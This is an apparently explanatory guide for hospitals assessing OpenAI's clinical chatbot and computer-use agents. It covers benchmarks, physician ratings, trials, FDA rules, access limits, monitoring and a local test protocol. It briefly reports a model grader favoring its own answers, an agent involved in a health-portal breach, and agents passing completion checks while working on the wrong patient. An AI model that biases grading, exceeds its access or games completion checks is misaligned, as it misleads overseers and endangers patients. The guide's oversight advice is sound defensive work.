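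Suppose a patient writes that a painful knee is no better after six weeks of physical therapy. The agent opens the message in the Epic inbox, reads the earlier notes and drafts a reply for the clinician. The clinician decides the patient needs an MRI and orders one. The agent then opens the insurer's website, enters the diagnosis and therapy dates, attaches the relevant note and stops before clicking "Submit". A staff member checks the form against the chart, then submits the form. The BAA covers this work on a Windows computer but not in a cloud browser.

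The agent works in a loop, which OpenAI's *Computer use* describes for developers. A program on the computer sends the model a screenshot. The model returns one or more actions, such as clicking or typing text, and the program carries them out in order. The program then sends a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the model returns no more actions.

The main advantage of this approach is that it works with websites that offer no direct data connection. However, the agent can make mistakes that a data connection largely avoids. For example, if two charts are open, the agent might copy a date from the wrong one, and the finished form would look normal.

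OpenAI is developing these agents with CVS Health, Cigna, Abridge and Ambience. The work covers authorization requests, referrals, discharge planning and contact with patients between visits. Cigna is an insurer and CVS owns another, Aetna, so two of the four partners receive authorization requests. Abridge and Ambience already build on OpenAI's API, so a hospital could first encounter these agents through one of them. It should ask that supplier the same questions it would ask OpenAI.

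### OpenAI's results for agents

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated Epic-style inbox tasks that physicians designed. In one, the agent had to read notes about a child's fracture and a log of the child's weight. It then drafted ibuprofen instructions and cast-care advice, and wrote separate chart notes. It left the message unsent and the notes unsigned for a clinician to approve. The task was demanding because the right dose depends on finding the child's current weight.

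Pennic reported that reviewers rated the agent's work clinically safe in 99% of 325 tasks. Physicians found it "very" or "extremely" helpful in 93% of 646 assessments. The helpfulness ratings reflect physicians' opinions and don't measure how much time the agent saved.

Because the 99% figure is rounded, two, three or four of the 325 tasks had unsafe results. If there were three, the unsafe rate in the test was 0.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.7%. At that rate, a hospital system that gave the agent 1,000 similar tasks a day would get about nine unsafe results daily, though anything from two to 27 would be consistent with the test.

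Most of those would be drafts, so they would harm a patient only if a clinician approved them. But unsafe drafts would be rare enough that clinicians could easily start skimming. Someone who checks 20 drafts a day would see an unsafe one about every five or six working days, after approving roughly 100 good ones. For drug doses in particular, the hospital could require the clinician to confirm the patient's weight and the calculation separately, instead of approving the whole message with one click.

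The calculation also depends on the hospital's tasks resembling OpenAI's. The company ran the models at maximum reasoning effort, which usually takes longer and costs more. The 99% may not apply to a hospital that chooses a faster setting.

### Why an agent can be safe and still not finish

HealthAdminBench, an independent test of agents on administrative healthcare work, reports weaker results. In April 2026, the best scores were 36.3% for whole tasks and 82.8% for subtasks, the steps within each task.

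These numbers are consistent because one failed step is enough to spoil a task. If an agent gets each step right 82.8% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish 39% of five-step tasks and only 15% of ten-step tasks. To finish 95% of ten-step tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. In practice errors tend to cluster, since an agent that opens the wrong page will probably fail the next few steps too, but a single error can still spoil the task. For example, an insurer can reject an authorization request that has the right patient, diagnosis and dates but no supporting note.

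The result is consistent with OpenAI's 99% figure, which measures safety. An agent that gives up halfway through a form may have done nothing unsafe. The tasks also differ, since OpenAI's 325 were clinical inbox tasks. For a hospital that wants to save staff time on prior authorizations, the share of whole tasks finished is the more useful number, because staff may save little time if they must find and repair the faulty step in most requests.

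The April scores predate GPT-6 Astra, and agents have improved quickly, so current ones probably do better. A buyer should ask OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra's score on whole tasks in HealthAdminBench and its score on PhysicianBench, another independent test, which appeared in May.

An agent can get a good completion score despite making errors. It can reach the confirmation page after working on the wrong patient or leaving out required information, and a test that checks only for the confirmation would count this as a success. A hospital's own trial should compare each field of the submitted form with the chart.

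### Limits a hospital can set

The strongest limit on an agent is what its account is permitted to do. If staff run it from a physician's Epic login, it may be able to reach everything the physician can, including orders. A separate login that only allows reading charts and saving drafts would prevent the agent from signing orders or sending messages, even if it misunderstood its instructions. The hospital's Epic team would have to create that login and should check that the audit log still shows which employee started each task.

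Workspace administrators can require approvals for agents, in addition to using role-based access and audit logs. For connected apps, OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* also lists limits on actions and web domains. Administrators can't set separate plugin permissions for phones and desktop computers. If a role can use a plugin, it can do so wherever that plugin works. A hospital that wants charts read only on its own computers has to enforce this through Epic or its device management.

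Software built on the API needs closer inspection because the developer's own program carries out the model's clicks. OpenAI tells developers that this program must enforce execution limits and permission rules. A hospital buying such software should ask to see what happens when the agent tries to open a forbidden site or submit a form without approval.

Hospitals should take similar care with the more than 20 plugins that OpenAI added in November. They include Availity and Stedi, which handle transactions with insurers, and Redox, which moves data between health systems. Switching on a plugin, or accepting the warning that may appear during setup, does not extend the BAA to it. The hospital should find out what data each plugin sends out and whether it can take actions or only read data.

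Monitoring can't depend on staff reporting problems. When the European hospital that Yuksel studied moved its own Epic assistant from a pilot to routine use, it received less feedback, and the study recommends adding automated monitoring. For agents, a hospital could automatically flag any task that involves more than one patient's chart and have someone review a random sample of the rest each week.

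The breach of Australia's Medicare portal is a good reason to put some limits where the model can't affect them, in Epic accounts and the hospital's network. It doesn't show that the controls in ChatGPT for Healthcare fail, because the agent involved was not one of OpenAI's public products. The portal's agency learned of the breach only months later, so a hospital should also watch its own access logs and not count on OpenAI to alert it.

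## Judging whether the answers are good enough for clinical use

A hospital can configure ChatGPT for Healthcare correctly and still get poor clinical advice from it. Most of the published evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test questions graded in a fixed way. There is less evidence from physicians' ratings of the product, and very little on what happens to patients when clinicians use it. There appears to be no independent trial of ChatGPT for Healthcare or ChatGPT for Clinicians.

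### How HealthBench turns physicians' criteria into a score

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests a model by having it write the next reply in 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for judging the replies, which add points for things a good answer contains and subtract points for harmful ones. Another model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria each reply meets. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

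For example, a physician might ask what dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, to give an 82-year-old with atrial fibrillation who weighs 58 kg.

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the reduced dose, 2.5 mg twice a day | +8 | Yes |
| Gives the patient's age and weight as the reasons | +7 | Yes |
| Advises checking kidney function | +5 | No |
| Suggests adding daily aspirin without a reason | −6 | Yes |

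The answer earns 8 + 7 − 6 = 9 points out of a possible 20, or 45%. Without the aspirin advice, which raises the risk of bleeding, it would score 75%. An answer that gave only the right dose would score 40%, so a dangerous answer can outscore a harmless but incomplete one. The grader can't deduct points for a mistake that no criterion covers, such as an invented study.

In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations about clinicians' own work: consultations, documentation and medical research. Longer answers tend to meet more criteria, so OpenAI adjusts scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its raw score, and each character beyond that lowers the score by 0.00294 points on the 100-point scale, so a 4,000-character answer loses about 5.9 points.

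The adjustment can change which model comes first. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), Claude Opus 5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 67.9 to 62.4 on raw scores but loses by 57.8 to 59.1 after the adjustment. A busy clinician may well prefer the shorter answer. A hospital comparing products should check which score each supplier quotes.

### What current models score

The InclusionMed Collaboration (2026), in *InclusionMed*, ran 22 models on HealthBench Professional and four other medical benchmarks. It dropped the original HealthBench because the scores of the eight models it tried were too close together to be useful. These are length-adjusted HealthBench Professional scores for three leading models:

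| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating with patients | 82.0 | 69.8 | 64.4 |
| Assessment and diagnosis | 67.7 | 62.9 | 59.4 |
| Treatment planning | 63.3 | 58.4 | 53.8 |
| Medical calculation | 56.3 | 48.4 | 54.0 |
| Illness affecting several body systems | 55.4 | 39.3 | 40.5 |

GPT-6 Astra scores highest in every row, but the models are better at explaining care to patients than at planning it. Most of them do worst on illness affecting several body systems, which is common among hospital inpatients. A hospital should also ask which model its staff will get, because OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 Luna does clearly worse on clinical reasoning.

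OpenAI wrote this benchmark, and its model GPT-5.4 grades the answers. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers when asked to compare them with other models'. Grading against physicians' criteria leaves less room for favoritism but doesn't rule it out. Without the length adjustment, Claude Opus 5.5 does slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on the criteria for medical accuracy.

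OpenAI also had physicians answer the HealthBench Professional questions in their own specialties, with web access and no time limit. ChatGPT for Clinicians, then running GPT-5.4, scored higher than both the physicians and GPT-5.4 without the clinical workspace. The comparison with GPT-5.4 alone matters more for a buyer because it suggests that tests of the model without the workspace may understate the product's performance. The comparison with physicians is less informative because it covers only written replies to a chat message, and leaves out examining the patient, noticing what the patient didn't mention and following up.

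Models score lower when they have to finish a whole job. On PhysicianBench, where agents work in a simulated record system, GPT-6 Astra completed 46% of cases, while the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, completed 62%. On CHI-Bench, which covers prior authorization and other administrative work, GPT-6 Astra completed 16%. Neither test used OpenAI's own computer-use agents, so the results are only a rough guide to how those agents would perform.

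### What a score leaves out

A high average score can hide serious errors. In *NPCBench* (2026), a test on a cancer of the upper throat, GPT-5.1 had the highest average score of the models compared but made a major error in 15 of its 103 answers (14.6%). Claude 4.6 scored 11 points lower but had almost the same rate of major errors. The rate of major errors is more useful to a hospital than the average score, but suppliers seldom present it first.

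Benchmark questions also include the facts that a clinician would have to gather. In *InclusionMed*, most of the top models were weakest at asking for missing information. If a physician doesn't mention that a patient is pregnant, the model may not ask, and may give a confident answer that doesn't account for the pregnancy.

A good answer doesn't guarantee that the person reading it will make a good decision. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026), a randomized study, found that models working alone identified the relevant conditions in about 95% of cases, while people using the same models did so in less than 35%. Clinicians would ask better questions and spot more mistakes, but the gap is large enough that a hospital should test how well its clinicians perform with the tool, as well as testing the tool alone.

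### The 99.6% rating

When OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians, it reported that physicians had rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate. The physicians were OpenAI advisors who tried the product in 6,924 conversations during their daily work before release, according to Fierce Healthcare. If each conversation produced one rating, about 28 responses were not rated safe and accurate.

Without a comparison group, it isn't clear how often the same physicians would have approved answers from a colleague or another chatbot. Combining "safe" and "accurate" also hides how serious the 28 failures were. OpenAI doesn't mention a second physician checking the ratings, although physicians often disagree. In the study by Feng and colleagues, two physicians judging the same pair of answers were within one step of each other on a five-step scale only about three-quarters of the time.

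A high safety rating doesn't mean that a model's answers are useful. Stanford HAI's *How Well Do Large Language Models Support Clinician Information Needs* reports an early test of GPT-4 in which twelve clinicians judged 93% of the answers safe, but only 41% of the answers matched the known answer. Current models are far better, but the safety ratings that OpenAI reported, 99.1% for answers from charts and 99% for agents, still don't measure usefulness.

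### Evidence from use in care

The strongest study of an OpenAI model in actual care is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. It compared clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o inside the clinics' record software. It checked the clinician's work at set points in the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant the work needed a second look.

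Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. These are relative reductions, so most errors remained. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, but this difference could easily be due to chance. In its launch post, OpenAI calls the study "early evidence" that AI can improve care. That is a fair description of the results on errors, but the study does not show that patients' health improved.

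The main reason not to apply these numbers to a US hospital is the way AI Consult was designed. It checked visits automatically, whereas ChatGPT for Healthcare responds only when a clinician asks it something, so ChatGPT can't catch an error the clinician doesn't suspect. Penda also coached its clinicians to pay attention to the warnings. A US hospital has sicker patients and more specialists, who probably make different mistakes. On the other hand, GPT-4o is now old, and a current model might do better in the same role. The study also isn't independent evidence, because OpenAI employees co-wrote it.

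Randomized trials of physicians using a chatbot are closer to how the hospital product would be used, though the main ones used GPT-4 and written cases. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult diagnostic cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored considerably higher than either group, so seeing the right answer on the screen evidently did not always lead physicians to give it. The next year, the same group tested 92 physicians on decisions about managing patients in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it but took longer over each case.

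The 2026 trials have moved toward testing chatbots with real patients, but they have not tested OpenAI's product. Tao and colleagues, for example, tested a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist. In a news article on the dispute over clinical chatbots, Spichak noted a general lack of independent evaluations and of data on whether these tools improve patients' outcomes.

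### The arguments over clinical use

**Invented and misread sources.** On launch day, Axios' *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors* (2026) warned about relying on a "sometimes hallucinatory chatbot". In the earlier Stanford test, invented citations were the main reason clinicians judged some of GPT-4's answers harmful. OpenAI's response to this concern is trusted clinical search. On 355 questions where three physicians had each named the right sources, ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than human physicians did. This is good evidence that it finds the right papers, but it doesn't show that the papers support what the answer says.

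**Deferring to wrong answers.** OpenAI's main safeguard is the clinician, who must verify the output and remains responsible for care. The American Medical Association takes a similar view of the physician's role. But a trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues (2025) suggests that physicians don't reliably catch ChatGPT's errors, even when they have had training in AI. Among the 44 physicians, all of whom had such training, those who saw ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73% on diagnosis, against 85% for those who saw advice without errors. As a precaution, a hospital could have clinicians write down their own assessment before they ask ChatGPT. This takes time, so the hospital might require it only for diagnosis and high-risk treatment.

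**Loss of skill.** Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopy. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. The study was observational, and spotting growths on a screen is a different skill from reasoning about a diagnosis. Reading a well-sourced answer may also teach a clinician something. The risk seems greater for trainees, who have yet to acquire the skill, and a hospital could reasonably set stricter rules for them.

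**Uneven performance.** Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the same emergency cases with different descriptions of the patient. Some models recommended mental health assessments far more often when the patient was, for example, homeless, and advanced scans more often when the patient was rich. Newer models may have improved, but the usual benchmarks wouldn't show it, because they break down results by specialty and task but rarely by patient group. About 93% of the tasks in the benchmark *InclusionMed* are in English, so a hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients would learn little from it about answers in Spanish.

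**Unapproved chatbots.** OpenAI argues for an approved chatbot partly because clinicians already use their own. The patient-safety organization ECRI ranked misuse of AI chatbots first in its *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026*, and it recommends governing them with an oversight committee, clinician training and performance audits. This partly supports OpenAI's case, but approving a workspace doesn't make the underlying model more accurate, and staff may trust an answer more because the hospital has approved the tool.

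### General-purpose against specialized tools

Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether a general chatbot can match one built for medicine. The first began as a 2025 preprint by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, and *Nature Medicine* published a later version in June. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, that version compared GPT-5.2 and two other general models with two medical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models outperformed the medical tools on all three tests. On HealthBench, GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

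Feng and colleagues had 149 physicians compare answers to real clinical questions without knowing which tool had written each one. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 15%, and rated the two about equal in the rest. OpenEvidence also came out ahead on questions taken from HealthBench, the benchmark on which it had lost by a wide margin in the other study.

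Neither study is neutral. Vishwanath and colleagues took their physician questions from a hospital's ChatGPT system, and according to the *Peer Review File* (2026), a peer reviewer told them that the first version had "fundamental flaws". OpenEvidence supplied the questions for the second study, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Its authors don't work for OpenEvidence, and they analyzed the results without knowing which tool was which. Only 1.2% of the physicians contacted finished the survey. GPT-5.5's answers were usually shorter than its rivals', which hurt its ratings. When its answers were longer, physicians rated it about as accurate as its rivals.

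Feng's study is probably more useful to a hospital for assessing answers to quick clinical questions, because specialists judged the answers directly instead of scoring them against a fixed list. But it tested GPT-5.5 with ordinary web search and little added instruction, not ChatGPT for Healthcare with trusted clinical search. A hospital that already pays for a specialized tool has no good reason to drop it on the present evidence.

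### Where the law and the contract draw the line

US law exempts some clinical decision support, meaning software that informs a clinician's decision about a patient, from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. It gives recommendations to health professionals, not patients.
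4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

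In the 2024 addendum to its contract, OpenAI says the service is not meant for use "in a manner that constitutes a medical device" or as a substitute for clinicians. It accepts no responsibility for any diagnosis or treatment, and makes the hospital responsible for matching each output to the right patient.

OpenAI promotes its healthcare products for help with diagnosis. Its launch post shows a neurologist asking about a patient with cognitive decline after a stroke, and ChatGPT answering with a table of possible diagnoses and the likelihood of each. The help page for ChatGPT for Clinicians lists "Reasoning through differentials", or weighing possible diagnoses, as a common use.

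These uses can fit the law and the contract, because the law allows software to suggest diagnoses to a clinician who can check the reasoning. The likelihoods are the hardest part to defend, since a neurologist can open the cited studies but can't trace how the model turned them into a likelihood for this patient. A disclaimer doesn't settle what the product is for, because the FDA also considers how the company advertises it.

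A hospital can stay well within the limits by asking clinicians to use the list as a reminder of what to consider and to ignore the ranking unless they can justify it themselves. It should also tell staff not to upload scans or heart tracings for interpretation. ChatGPT accepts images, but this use does not meet the first condition.

### A test to run before adoption

The addendum already requires the hospital to test accuracy in its own uses. Past cases are the safest to test on, because no patient's care depends on the result. A hospital could choose one use, such as treatment questions in general medicine, and collect 300 questions its clinicians have asked, with enough of the chart to answer them. The sample should include patients who speak other languages and patients with several illnesses.

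Two clinicians of similar experience then answer each question separately. Both use the hospital's usual references, and a coin toss decides which of them also uses ChatGPT. This measures what ChatGPT adds to a clinician's work, which a test of ChatGPT alone would not measure.

An assistant puts both answers into the same format and removes anything that reveals the source. Two specialists in the relevant field review each pair without knowing which answer involved ChatGPT, and a third settles disagreements. The reviewers mainly mark major errors, defined in advance as those that could seriously harm a patient if someone followed the advice. They should also record omissions and check that the cited sources support each answer.

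Reviewers in Feng's study took a median of about two minutes per comparison. At that speed, two reviewers would need about 21 hours in total to compare 300 pairs. Two minutes is too short to check sources, so ten minutes per comparison is more realistic, which would bring the total to 100 hours. An AI grader could reduce the work, but only after the hospital has compared its judgments with those of the hospital's own physicians. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) provides a public set of 9,217 physician scores that would help a hospital choose a grader.

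The hospital should set the stopping rule before it sees any results. One option is to count only the pairs in which exactly one answer contains a major error, and to stop the test if the ChatGPT answer is the one with the error in each of the first six. If the two methods were equally safe, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of this happening. The hospital should also pause the test after any error that could have killed a patient, until someone has worked out the cause.

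If the test runs to the end, the hospital could require that the ChatGPT group made no more major errors than the other group and either saved time or gave better answers. A test of 300 cases can miss rare errors, so the hospital also needs to monitor the first months of real use.

In a separate exercise, the hospital can measure how often clinicians accept wrong answers from ChatGPT. It gives them 20 invented cases, each with a prepared ChatGPT answer, plants a mistake in half of the answers, and counts how many mistakes they catch. If they miss many, the hospital should change how staff use the tool before it extends access. OpenAI also replaces its models often, so the hospital should keep 50 of the original cases and rerun them whenever the model changes.
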